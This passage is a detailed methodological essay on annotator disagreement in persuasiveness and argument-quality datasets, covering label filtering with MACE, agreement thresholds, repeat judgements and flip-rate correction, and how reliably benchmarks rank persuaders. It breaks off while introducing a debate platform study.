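The evidence therefore can't place the ceiling more precisely than between 0.7 and 0.8. The paper also gives scores from the MACE model, but these are probabilities rather than averages, so applying the formula to them has no clear justification. They behaved similarly to the averages, with a correlation of 0.42 between halves and 0.53 for the best model.

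### How MACE decides which labels to trust

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) also helps remove disputed items. As *What is the ground truth?* (2021) describes it, each annotator gives an item's true label with a certain probability, called their competence. Otherwise, the annotator "spams", choosing a label out of habit regardless of the item. One spammer might always say yes, and another might pick at random.

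MACE first guesses the labels, then uses them to estimate each annotator's competence, uses those estimates to improve the labels, and repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing much. It keeps every annotator but gives more weight to the competent ones.

Suppose five people compare two arguments. Each has a competence of 0.6 and picks either argument with equal probability when spamming, so each gives the true label 80 per cent of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). If they split four to one, MACE puts the probability that the majority is right at 98 per cent. If they split three to two, the probability is 80 per cent. If one of the three in the majority is a pure guesser, with a competence of 0, that vote has no weight and the probability falls to 50 per cent.

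MACE also calculates the entropy of each item, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all the labels are equally probable. According to *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds* (2023), the entropy reflects both the annotators' competence and how much they agree. Researchers can use it to discard the least certain items. A threshold of 0.95 keeps the 95 per cent of items with the lowest entropy, so a label that is kept may have a probability below 95 per cent.

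Toledo and colleagues tried this on their single arguments as an alternative to their own cleaning method, which removed unreliable workers. Kappa was 0.08 with a threshold of 0.95 and 0.09 with a threshold of 0.85. Both were slightly below the 0.10 from their own method, so they kept it.

### From 16,927 pairs to 11,650

*Which argument is more convincing?* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016) introduced UKPConvArg1, the best-known collection of arguments compared in pairs. The researchers took arguments from two debate websites on 16 questions, such as whether schools should require physical education, and treated each side of a question as a separate topic. They paired every argument with every other within each of the 32 topics. Five online workers judged each pair, choosing the more convincing argument or calling them equal, and wrote a short reason. The researchers read the reasons and rejected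 1,161 answers for faults such as copied text or nonsense.

They then reduced the collection in three steps:

| Step | Pairs removed | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs judged | | 16,927 |
| Remove the 5 per cent with the least certain MACE labels | 846 | 16,081 |
| Remove ties | 3,289 | 12,792 |
| Remove pairs that break a consistent order | 1,142 | 11,650 |

UKPConvArgStrict keeps 69 per cent of the original pairs. Most of the pairs removed were ties, which made up about a fifth of the labels left after the MACE step. An annotator can decide on a tie after careful thought, but the strict version doesn't test whether a model can recognise that two arguments are equally good.

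The last step removes loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The researchers added the pairs to a network one at a time, from most to least trustworthy, and left out any pair that would complete a loop. A vote against the MACE label counted ten times as much as a vote for it, so pairs with any dissent tended to come late, when they were more likely to complete a loop.

On average, this removed 35 of about 400 pairs per topic. Adding the pairs in random order instead removed 42, and adding the least trustworthy first removed 60. If coin tosses had decided the winners, a quarter of all sets of three arguments would have formed loops. The small number of removals therefore suggests that the votes mostly follow a shared order. The consistency of the strict version is not evidence of this, because the procedure guarantees it.

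The cleaned labels can still be unreliable. A pair that split the workers three to two stays in the strict version if the MACE cut doesn't remove it and its label happens to fit the order, yet five new workers could easily reverse that label. *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2018) therefore overstates their quality in saying they "can be considered to be noise-free".

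### The "human upper bound" of 0.935

Habernal and Gurevych's two models got 76 and 78 per cent of the pairs right in the strict version. The researchers compared these results with a "human upper bound" of 0.93, which readers could easily take to mean that an ordinary person gets 93 per cent right.

The figure, 0.935 before rounding, comes from a pilot study. For each pair, the researchers took the worker with the highest MACE rank among those who had judged it and checked that person's answer against the MACE label. This exaggerates ordinary human accuracy in three ways:

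- It uses the best-ranked person on each pair instead of a typical one.
- That person's answer helped to determine the label, and MACE gave it more weight than anyone else's.
- The ranks themselves depend on how well each worker matched the MACE labels, so the best-ranked worker is by definition someone who usually matches them.

Counting a person's own vote has a large effect in a small panel. If five people toss coins to choose between two arguments, each will match the panel's majority 69 per cent of the time, while a sixth person tossing a coin will match it 50 per cent of the time.

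The researchers point out that the best-ranked worker on a pair was, on average, only about 11th in the overall ranking, which made them a "decently performing worker" rather than an exceptional one. This answers part of the first objection but not the other two. The paper does not report kappa or alpha, citing Passonneau and Carpenter's criticism of such coefficients for crowdsourced data, and so gives no figure for how often two ordinary workers agreed.

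A fairer estimate would compare each worker with a label made only from the other workers' answers. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of baseline to compare language models with people who rated computer code and its documentation. Even this baseline would not be an upper bound on a model's score, because a model can predict the majority label better than an individual does.

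The gap between 0.78 and 0.93 is therefore a poor measure of how much the models could have improved. Toledo and colleagues' BERT model reached 0.83 on the same pairs in 2019. It is more useful to compare the models with that team's rule of always choosing the longer argument, which scored 0.76, the same as the weaker of the two 2016 models.

### How many coin tosses pass an agreement rule

A simpler filter keeps only the items on which a minimum share of annotators agreed. Toledo and colleagues had workers judge about 14,000 pairs of arguments and kept the 9,100 on which at least 70 per cent chose the same winner. Gretz and colleagues had seven judges compare 850 pairs to decide between two scoring methods, and the same 70 per cent rule removed 27 per cent of the pairs.

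The rule is much stricter with 16 voters than with seven. A pair with seven voters passes if at least five agree. If all seven voted by tossing a coin, that would happen in 58 of the 128 possible outcomes, so 45 per cent of pairs would pass on average. A pair with 16 voters needs at least 12 to agree, which would happen less than 8 per cent of the time with coin tosses.

Suppose half of the pairs in a collection divide the population evenly and the other half have a favourite that 90 per cent of people choose. The 70 per cent rule would have these effects:

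| | 7 voters | 16 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided pairs that pass | 45% | 8% |
| Pairs with a 90 per cent favourite that pass | 97% | 98% |
| Evenly divided pairs among those kept | 32% | 7% |
| Perfect model's score before filtering | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect model's score after filtering | 84% | 96% |

With seven voters, nearly a third of the pairs that appear to have a clear winner have one only by chance, and no model could predict those winners. The perfect model's score also rises by 9 or 21 percentage points, even though the model has not changed.

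Something like this could have happened with the 850 pairs. If annotators were evenly divided on some pairs and unanimous on the rest, a loss of 27 per cent would mean that they were evenly divided on about half the pairs and that 30 per cent of the pairs kept had a winner by chance. This is an extreme case, because many real pairs would have moderate majorities.

IBM's 16 votes per pair protect much better against chance winners, but the rule would discard about 83 per cent of pairs on which people would split 60 to 40, even though such pairs have a real favourite. These pairs require a program to distinguish a good argument from a slightly better one. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that methods of the time did not deal with arguments of similar quality, and suggest adding a third answer for such pairs.

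### Seven per cent of the images

The most drastic filtering in persuasion research is in a study of images, *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The study tested whether models that process both images and text can tell whether a picture supports a message such as "Make coffee at home". It used 14,161 computer-generated images from the PVP collection, which viewers had rated from 0 to 10. Krippendorff's alpha for those ratings was 0.151.

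The researchers first turned the ratings into yes/no votes, comparing each score with the same viewer's other scores to allow for generous and harsh viewers. A score above the viewer's third quartile (the cutoff for their top quarter of scores) became a vote for "persuasive", and a score below the first quartile became a vote for "unpersuasive". They discarded the scores in between. Alpha rose to 0.292. Part of this rise may come from adjusting for generous and harsh viewers, and part from discarding the middle scores. The published figures do not separate the two effects.

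They then kept only the images for which at least 75 per cent of the votes agreed. This left 1,029 images, or 7 per cent, and alpha rose to 0.500.

That last figure comes from the same votes that decided which images to keep, so some increase was inevitable. If four viewers voted on every image by tossing coins, alpha would be 0. A 75 per cent rule would keep images with a vote of four to none or three to one, which is 10 of the 16 possible outcomes. Among the images kept, a fifth would be unanimous and the rest would split three to one, raising alpha to 0.20 even though every vote was random.

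The study's result is well above 0.20, so the viewers shared some opinions. Its figures match a collection in which every image has four votes and half of the images are unanimous. But four new viewers rating the 1,029 images would probably have an alpha below 0.500, because some of the original agreement was luck.

He and colleagues call this use of the same ratings to choose items and to measure agreement "double dipping". They show that it can also make agreement look lower. On the code summaries that divided their raters most, agreement between people fell to around zero, and a language model seemed to match the raters better than they matched one another. When they put one human rater in the model's place and used the other raters to select the disputed summaries, that person seemed to have a similar advantage.

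### What a score on the surviving items leaves out

Toledo and colleagues' best model chose the right winner in 80 per cent of the 9,100 pairs that passed the agreement rule. They did not report its accuracy on the 4,900 pairs that failed. If it did no better than chance on those, its accuracy on all the pairs that workers judged would be about 70 per cent.

A model's score on items that annotators agree on may not hold for disputed ones. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) measured the difference for political texts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. Three doctoral students and 13 language models answered yes/no questions about texts from 14 published studies, such as whether a passage concerned taxes. The researchers held out each student in turn and called a text clear if the other two agreed. In the seven studies with higher agreement, the models matched the held-out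 student about 89 per cent of the time on clear texts and 66 per cent on disputed ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81 and 65 per cent.

This design avoids part of the double dipping, because the student whose answer serves as the test has no role in sorting the texts. But when two students disagree on a yes/no question, the third always forms a majority with one of them. The 66 per cent is therefore how often models matched a two-to-one majority. A different trio of students might have produced the opposite majority on many of those texts, so some of the drop comes from the labels rather than the models.

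A similar but smaller drop appears in persuasion data. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019) trained a model on raw votes from UKPConvArg1, using one worker's answer per pair. The model correctly predicted 79 per cent of the cleaned consensus labels but only 72 per cent of individual workers' choices. The second figure is the relevant one for predicting which argument a particular reader will prefer.

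Leaving out the middle of the scale can raise a model's score even when the labels have not been cleaned. Gretz and colleagues tested their best model on only the top and bottom 10 per cent of arguments, and its correlation rose from a little over 0.5 to between 0.71 and 0.73. Any model with a correlation of 0.52 would show such a rise, though they describe it as an important property of a good model. If the arguments' scores and the model's predictions followed bell curves, removing the middle 80 per cent would by itself raise the correlation to about 0.74. The model was no better at judging the extreme arguments than its overall correlation implied.

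However, judges often agree on which of two arguments with similar scores is better. Gretz and colleagues also had seven judges compare arguments whose weighted-average scores were at most 0.25 apart. Only 15 per cent of these pairs failed the 70 per cent rule, compared with the 55 per cent that coin tosses would produce. The argument the judges preferred had the higher score in only 66 per cent of cases. Many of these arguments probably differed in quality, but ten yes/no answers were too few to show it. Discarding pairs because their individual scores are close would therefore remove many that people can tell apart.

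### When filtering is justified

A good reason to remove disputed pairs is that labels decided by luck add noise to a test without helping to distinguish good models from bad ones. Suppose one model judges 80 per cent of the pairs with a clear favourite correctly and another judges 70 per cent correctly. If half of the test consists of evenly divided pairs, on which both score 50 per cent, the gap between them shrinks from ten percentage points to five, and researchers would need roughly four times as many pairs to detect it.

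Cleaner labels can also help in training. Simpson and Gurevych trained several models on either the cleaned labels or one raw vote per pair and tested them all on cleaned labels. With the raw votes, one model's accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Another's fell only from 0.79 to 0.77, because it was designed to cope with contradictory preferences. The comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering, since each cleaned label also combined five votes.

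Filtering can also suit the research question. Lee and colleagues say that persuasiveness depends on the viewer. They chose images with enough agreement because they wanted to study how models reason about a picture's contents without also having to model its viewers. A small set of clear cases is reasonable for that purpose. Their fine-tuned models scored between 72 and 76 per cent at recognising images that most viewers found unusually persuasive or unpersuasive. These scores do not show how the models would do on the other 93 per cent of the collection.

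The benefit of removing disputed arguments also depends on why annotators disagreed. Removing them loses little if the annotators were careless or misread the question. But if the annotators had different tastes, filtering removes arguments that appeal strongly to some people and not to others, and those may most interest anyone studying persuasion.

Researchers can get most of the advantages of filtering without hiding the disputed items. He et al. recommend reporting results separately for items with high, partial and low agreement, along with how well people do on each. This is safer than reporting only high-agreement items, because there can be very few of them. In one of their datasets, six raters scored how well short notes described changes to a program, and all six agreed on only 8.5 per cent of the notes.

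It also helps to select items with one set of votes and score models with another. With IBM's 16 votes per pair, eight workers' votes could decide whether a pair has a clear winner, and the other eight could supply the label. Some pairs that seemed clear to the first group would divide the second, and the proportion that did would show how much of the original agreement was luck. Habernal and Gurevych published every worker's answers alongside the strict version, so others can restore the ties and disputed pairs and test models on them.

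## Separating differences of opinion from noise

Researchers can learn more about why people disagreed over an argument by asking them the same question again. If everyone repeats their first answer, the disagreement reflects different opinions. If people change their answers, at least part of the disagreement is noise, such as slips, guesses and passing moods.

### Three situations with the same kappa

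Suppose that 70 per cent of the answers about every pair of arguments favour the same one, which appears first half the time. At least three situations would produce these answers:

| | Opinion only | Noise only | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who really prefer the popular argument | 70% | 100% | 80% |
| Answers that go against the person's own preference | 0% | 30% | 17% |
| Answers for the popular argument | 70% | 70% | 70% |
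| Agreement between two people | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Kappa between two people | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| One person's agreement with their own earlier answers | 100% | 58% | 72% |

A model that always picks the popular argument matches 70 per cent of the recorded answers whether the disagreement is all noise or all opinion. But it matches everyone's real preference if the disagreement is all noise, and only 70 per cent of people's preferences if it is all opinion. The distinction does not affect the ceiling for averaged labels, because that calculation counts both mistakes and minority tastes as departures from the average. It matters when a benchmark is meant to measure how many readers would agree with a model's choice.

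In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's two ratings of how dominant a face looked correlated at 0.62, while different people's ratings correlated at only 0.37. Spearman's correction for measurement error divides 0.37 by 0.62 to estimate the correlation between two people's stable impressions. The result is about 0.60, so people differ about dominance even after allowing for inconsistency in their ratings. For gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, so people's stable impressions were nearly the same.

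Liking seems to be more personal. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports a correlation of 0.49 between listeners' first and second ratings. Private taste made up 59 to 75 per cent of the stable variation, depending on the style of singing or speech. That share rises to 80 to 90 per cent if differences in how generously people rate also count as taste. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* leaves those differences out, because someone who gives high ratings may like voices more or use the scale differently.

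### How often people repeat themselves about texts

Language researchers seldom ask annotators to judge the same item twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) found only 56 papers that reported such repeat judgements among more than 80,000 in the field's main archive. They proposed considering agreement between annotators together with each annotator's self-agreement. Low agreement between annotators combined with high self-agreement would suggest differing opinions. If both were low, the item would probably be ambiguous or difficult, or the work careless.

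Sixteen online workers labelled 50 disputed texts from each of four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and labelled them again two weeks later. They disagreed with one another 33 per cent of the time and with their own earlier labels 26 per cent of the time, so individual inconsistency could account for most of the disagreement between workers.

The attempt to classify individual texts failed. Two researchers marked each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels had no significant relation to the agreement figures. The two also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. Sixteen people are also too few to classify one text. If every text had the same 74 per cent chance of a repeated answer, the observed rates would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with the 16 that Abercrombie and colleagues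 found.

Repeat judgements on persuasiveness are even scarcer. Toledo and colleagues had a crowd relabel 500 pairs of arguments, but this tested the consistency of the average judgements rather than of individual annotators. The PVP researchers used repeated ratings only to screen out unreliable viewers. None of the persuasiveness datasets discussed so far includes a figure for how often people would make the same choice if asked again which of two arguments is more convincing.

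The closest evidence concerns techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues involving teenagers. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people each label 30 texts, then 174 or 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again. Annotators could name several techniques per text, so the researchers calculated alpha from how much two lists overlapped. Alpha averaged 0.44 between a person's own two rounds and about 0.32 between people. Disagreement between people was therefore about 68 per cent of the level expected by chance, and disagreement within one person was still 56 per cent of it.

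Some of those changes probably reflect learning, so counting every changed answer as an error would overstate the noise. Annotators' later answers were more detailed, and a language model labelled other texts slightly better when given 30 examples from the second round than when given examples from the first. Annotators also dropped the vague label "liking" more than half the time, often for a more specific one.

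*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) gives a more extreme case. Two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. Perhaps they had been less careful the first time, or had understood the task differently.

People's choices between two texts can also change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to questions they had previously asked. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time overall, 74 per cent when their original preference had been strong and 59 per cent when it had been slight.

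Ratings of how similar two texts are look steadier. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that alpha between annotators was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, but that individual annotators were highly consistent when they rated the same pairs again after a delay, with the two texts in reverse order. The differences between annotators were mostly small, with two people's ratings within one point of each other on a five-point scale about 80% of the time.

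Researchers sometimes attribute disagreement to differences of opinion without evidence that rules out noise. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.19 for judgements of which speaker was more persuasive. It attributes this to the subjectivity of persuasiveness rather than to noise, but either could produce that figure.

*ARGUS* (2026) also supports a similar conclusion, for annotators judging whether online comments tell a story. It grouped the annotators by how well they agreed, and kappa rose from 0.40 overall to 0.50 and 0.61 within the two groups. But sorting people by agreement raises agreement within the groups even when they differ only by chance. A fairer test would group annotators by their agreement on half of the comments and measure kappa on the other half.

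### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used repeat judgements to rescore models. They compare a model's answer with each annotator's primary label, which is the answer that person would give most often if they could judge the item attentively many times without remembering earlier answers. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the flip rate f, the probability that an answer differs from the person's primary label. With two possible labels, a person's two answers differ when exactly one of them is a flip. The rate of self-contradiction is therefore r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) ÷ 2.
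2. Correct each item's answers for flips. If a share p of annotators chose a label, the estimated share for whom it is the primary label is (p − f) ÷ (1 − 2f). A negative result becomes zero.
3. Draw a new set of labels for each item, preferably at least ten, using the corrected shares as probabilities.
4. Score the model against the new labels with any ordinary measure, such as accuracy.

In the "noise only" situation, people contradict themselves 42 per cent of the time, so the flip rate is (1 − √0.16) ÷ 2, or 0.30, and the corrected share is (0.7 − 0.3) ÷ 0.4, or 100 per cent. The same steps give 80 per cent for the mixed situation and 70 per cent, unchanged, when all the disagreement is opinion.

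Annotators rarely judge the same item often enough to give a flip rate for each person and item, so Gordon and colleagues pooled items that had divided annotators to a similar degree. Their largest dataset had 1.8 million online comments that people had labelled toxic or not, with about 100,000 repeat judgements. On comments that 55 to 60 per cent of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1 per cent of the time, so the flip rate was about 0.18. If six of ten people called such a comment toxic, correcting for flips raises that share to about 65 per cent.

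The researchers then scored an imaginary model that always gives the majority label. Ordinary scoring would give it 100 per cent on every task. Its accuracy was much lower on some tasks when each annotator counted separately:

| Task | Against the individual answers | After correcting for flips |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an article is credible | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Rate web pages for adult content | 79.1% | 79.5% |
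| Name the object in a photograph | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Identify the meaning of a word in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% |

A real model's AUC for ranking toxic comments above harmless ones fell from 0.97 to 0.73. The imaginary majority model also scored 0.73, so the fall came mostly from disagreement among people rather than the real model's mistakes.

Gordon and colleagues call the majority model's scores the highest possible, which is true of accuracy but not of recall. The real model had slightly higher recall than the majority model (0.499 against 0.494), and a model that labeled every comment toxic would have a recall of 1.

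To check the method, the researchers used 2,662 cases where one person had judged the same comment three or more times, and took that person's most common answer as the primary label. The correction moved scores in the right direction but left most of the error in place. It closed 27 per cent of the gap between accuracy measured on single answers and accuracy measured on these labels, and 36 per cent of the corresponding gap in AUC.

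### Applying the method to persuasiveness

The formulas work for any choice between two arguments. If people contradicted themselves about arguments as often as the chatbot users did about answers, 32 per cent of the time, the flip rate would be 0.20. An observed 70 to 30 split would then correspond to real preferences of about 83 to 17. These figures only illustrate the method, because the flip rate has to come from judgements of persuasiveness. Even for the chatbot answers, 0.20 may be too high, since the 32 per cent includes changes from a preference to "about the same".

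The method's other assumptions suit persuasiveness less well. When there are more than two labels, it assumes a flip is equally likely to land on any of the others. But someone who usually rates an argument 4 out of 5 is more likely to slip to 3 than to 1, and someone who prefers argument A is more likely to call a tie than to choose B.

An argument can also convince an annotator, who may then judge it differently the next time, and this change would look like noise. Asking again after a few minutes reduces this risk, but annotators may then remember their answers. Two studies that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed found that inconsistency grew with the interval between judgments.

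For datasets without repeat judgements, Gordon and colleagues suggest a technique from recommender systems. It predicts each person's answers from those of people who answer similarly, and counts wrong predictions as flips. These estimates can be far too high. For adult content, the technique gave a flip rate of 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent from actual repeat judgements. It also tends to count a stable but unusual taste as noise, which is a serious fault when the aim is to preserve opinions. The credibility result in the table depends on this technique.

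### Whose opinions the datasets contain

Researchers need each annotator's answers to separate differences of opinion from noise, and some knowledge of the annotators to interpret those opinions. Julia Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 argument-quality datasets in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* and found individual answers in only 24. People had labelled 85 of the datasets at least partly by hand, and 45 of those came with no information about the annotators' characteristics. Eleven gave gender and three gave political views. Only five used annotators chosen to balance some characteristic.

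Romberg and colleagues also ran a pilot analysis of four datasets with individual answers. Three contain labels for the Dagstuhl debate posts, from experts, students and online workers. The fourth, GAQCorpus, has labels from experts and online workers for a wider range of texts. Alpha for overall quality was low within most groups and usually lower when the researchers combined them:

| Annotators | Dagstuhl posts | GAQCorpus |
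|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Students | 0.23 | |
| Online workers | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Experts and students | 0.13 | |
| Experts and online workers | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Selecting labels also raised the students' figure. With all the students' labels, alpha was only 0.20 to 0.23 on the four dimensions in the pilot, compared with the 0.27 to 0.43 that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues obtained from the best-matching labels.

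The researchers then considered how far a model that had perfectly learned one group's average scores would be from another group's averages. On the three-point Dagstuhl scale, a perfect model of the students would differ from the experts' scores for overall quality by 0.69 points on average, and a perfect model of the online workers would differ by 0.43. In Wachsmuth and Werner's study, guessing the same score for every post was off by 0.45, which is better than the model of the students and almost as good as the model of the online workers. Some of each gap is noise, because the experts' averages come from only three people, and comparing two panels from the same group would show how much.

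The pilot's comparison of whole distributions is harder to interpret. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. This distance can't be smaller than the gap between the groups' averages, but the published distance between students and experts is 0.16, while their averages differ by 0.69. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 would halve that gap, which would still be more than 0.16. At least one of the two measures must therefore differ from its description, so conclusions that depend on the distances are unreliable.

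### Scoring models on the range of answers

Romberg and colleagues want future datasets to include individual answers from varied annotators, so that models can learn the range of opinion. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) makes a similar case for language research generally, and uses the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that conflicting views can't all hold. A benchmark can compare the share of people a model predicts will give each answer with the actual share, or test whether the model predicts particular people's answers.

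*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compares models with the distribution of people's answers about uncertain inferences. As a human baseline, the researchers had 30 new people rate 30 of the items. The new average ratings correlated with the original averages at 0.98, and at 0.97 when another 30 people saw slightly different wording. The researchers found no significant differences between the old and new distributions. But if they tested each item separately, with about 30 people on each side, only gaps of roughly 35 percentage points or more would have been significant.

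Persuasiveness datasets seldom have that many answers. Of the 24 datasets with individual answers in the 2025 review, only three have at least 20 answers for every item. If 70 per cent of a population prefers one argument, the share in a sample of five people will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. With 30 people, the typical error is 8 points, but the labels cost six times as much.

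Scoring against the distribution also treats noise as opinion. In all three situations with a kappa of 0.16, a model gets the best score by predicting a 70 to 30 split, even where everyone prefers the same argument. Gordon and colleagues also object that many systems have to make a single decision, so a model can predict the distribution perfectly and still make choices that many people dislike. For example, a charity that can send only one of two appeals will disappoint the same 30 per cent of readers however accurately it predicted the split.

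*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests whether a model can predict which of two answers a particular person preferred, given the person's question and notes about them. The model was right 72.8 per cent of the time for people outside its training data, compared with 59.6 per cent for a language model asked directly.

People repeated their strong preferences 74 per cent of the time, which implies that about 15 per cent of recorded choices go against the person's settled preference. Even a model that knew everyone's settled preferences would therefore match only about 85 per cent of the recorded choices, and the 72.8 per cent score is better compared with that ceiling than with 100 per cent. The ceiling is uncertain because it comes from only 46 repeated choices. The test left out ties and slight preferences, keeping 291 of 821 judgements, so the score doesn't cover close decisions.

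Repeat judgements take less work to collect than large panels. Markiewicz and colleagues added 750 of them to about 5,100 ordinary annotations, roughly 15 per cent more work. *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) released the individual records from that project. Each text was annotated by one person from each of five groups: teenagers, parents, teachers, psychologists and communication experts. With only one parent per text, nobody can tell whether an answer is typical of parents or peculiar to that person.

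### Using a benchmark for different readers

Persuasiveness labels reflect the judgments of the particular people who supplied them. Pauli and colleagues collected their comparisons of persuasive language from 18 people with degrees in the arts or humanities, a few of whom did most of the annotation. The labels could be highly reliable for such readers and still poorly predict what teenagers would say.

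If a dataset records annotators' characteristics, researchers can reweight the answers to fit another population. Suppose 80 per cent of younger readers and 40 per cent of older readers prefer argument A. In a sample that is three quarters young, 70 per cent of readers prefer A. In a population that is three quarters old, only 50 per cent do. A model that learned "A is more convincing" from the sample would predict a reader's choice in that population no better than a coin toss.

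Reweighting works only for recorded characteristics, and only if the few older readers in the sample resemble older readers elsewhere. Romberg and colleagues also warn that chance patterns in small groups can look like effects of people's backgrounds. Some datasets start from better samples. One used a representative sample of the US population to measure how arguments changed people's positions, and another used a representative sample of German internet users.

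Groups can differ in consistency as well as opinion. Among the annotators that Markiewicz and colleagues studied, experts agreed with their own earlier answers at an average alpha of 0.51, while the others averaged 0.39. If a new group agrees less than a benchmark's original annotators did, part of the drop may be noise.

Ratings from a small sample of the new readers can show how well the existing labels apply to them. If both groups' average ratings reflect the same underlying opinions, the averages should correlate at √(R₁ × R₂) by Spearman's formula, where R₁ and R₂ are their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.81, the expected correlation is 0.72. If the observed correlation is close to 0.72, noise can explain the mismatch between the groups. If it is only 0.36, the groups' underlying averages correlate at about 0.50, and even a model with a perfect score on the benchmark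 would often misjudge what the new readers find convincing.

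## Ranking persuaders from many conflicting judgements

Some benchmarks rank the people or models that write arguments rather than individual arguments. Each persuader's score is an average over many arguments and many readers, so the ranking can be dependable even if two readers seldom agree about a single argument. Averaging works when readers depart from the average in different directions, but it fails when they share a bias or when a few readers supply most of the answers.

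### How disagreement averages out

Suppose a model writes N arguments and K people rate each one, with new people for every argument. The standard error of the model's average score is the typical distance between that average and the one it would get from unlimited arguments and annotators:

standard error = √(V_items ÷ N + V_annotators ÷ (N × K))

As in the intraclass correlation, V_items is the variance between arguments and V_annotators is the variance between different people's scores for the same argument.

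Suppose V_items is 0.25 and V_annotators is 1 on a five-point scale, so the reliability of one person's score is only 0.20. If the model writes 200 arguments and three people rate each one, the standard error of its average rating is √(0.25 ÷ 200 + 1 ÷ 600), or 0.054 points. If people rate a second model's arguments the same way, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.076. The average ratings of two equally good models would differ by 0.2 points or more only about once in a hundred such comparisons.

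The standard error is larger if the same three people rate all 200 arguments. Suppose that 0.1 of the annotators' variance of 1 comes from lasting preferences for or against this model's style. Adding arguments doesn't average out those preferences, so that part of the variance is divided by three instead of 600. The standard error rises to 0.19, and even 10,000 arguments would reduce it only to 0.18. Dividing the original 600 ratings among 30 people would reduce it to 0.08.

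An annotator who is equally generous to every model doesn't change the ranking as long as everyone rates all the models, because the generosity raises every model's average by the same amount. A preference that all annotators share for one kind of argument is worse. If everyone gives long arguments an extra 0.3 points, the average for a model that writes long arguments will be 0.3 points too high, no matter how many arguments and annotators there are.

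### Agreement about items and agreement about systems

Translation research offers a direct comparison of the two levels. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. For every two translators who had marked the same documents, the researchers compared how they ranked the systems, using Kendall's tau:

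| | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking based on one document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Ranking based on all shared documents | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The translators agreed much more about the overall ranking across all the documents than about single documents. The Chinese translators agreed less than the German translators about single documents but more about the overall ranking, so item-level agreement doesn't show which of two benchmarks has the more dependable ranking. These figures somewhat overstate how dependable both rankings are, because some systems were so much better than others that almost any study would separate them.

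Reliable item scores can also fail to produce a ranking. Narayanan analysed online workers' ratings from SummEval, in which 16 systems had summarised the same 100 articles. The workers' average ratings were highly reliable, but the system explained only about 1 per cent of the variance, no more than chance would predict. The article explained 11 to 16 per cent, so the workers were consistently rating something that all the summaries of an article had in common. In experts' ratings, the system explained 18 to 34 per cent of the variance.

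A ranking from a small panel can look more precise than it is. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarised the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three Bangla speakers rated every model on the same 290 sentences. The usual statistical test, which treats those three people as the only annotators of interest, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When they treated the three as a sample of possible annotators, they found no significant differences. Leaving out one annotator changed the winner in two of the three possible cases.

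Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a dependable ranking would need 27 annotators for the same 290 sentences, and that with three annotators no number of sentences would be enough. The first estimate is probably too low because it treats the observed differences between the models' averages as real. Those differences were smaller than would be expected by chance, given how much the annotators' preferences conflicted. The models may not differ at all in general appeal, in which case more annotators would only show that they are tied.

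The emoji ratings also show how a bias can create a ranking. The number of emojis explained 79 per cent of the variance between the models' averages. Among outputs with equal numbers of emojis, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth place to first. Only one of the three annotators strongly preferred more emojis, adding about a third of a point for each, but that was enough to affect the average.

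### A ranking of 22 debaters

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (August 2026) is a large test of whether readers who disagree can rank persuaders. It introduces PERSUASIO, a platform where people and language models hold written debates under formal rules. Thirteen computer science students and nine model debaters held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The model debaters were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three versions: alone, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team that could also look up examples of political arguments.

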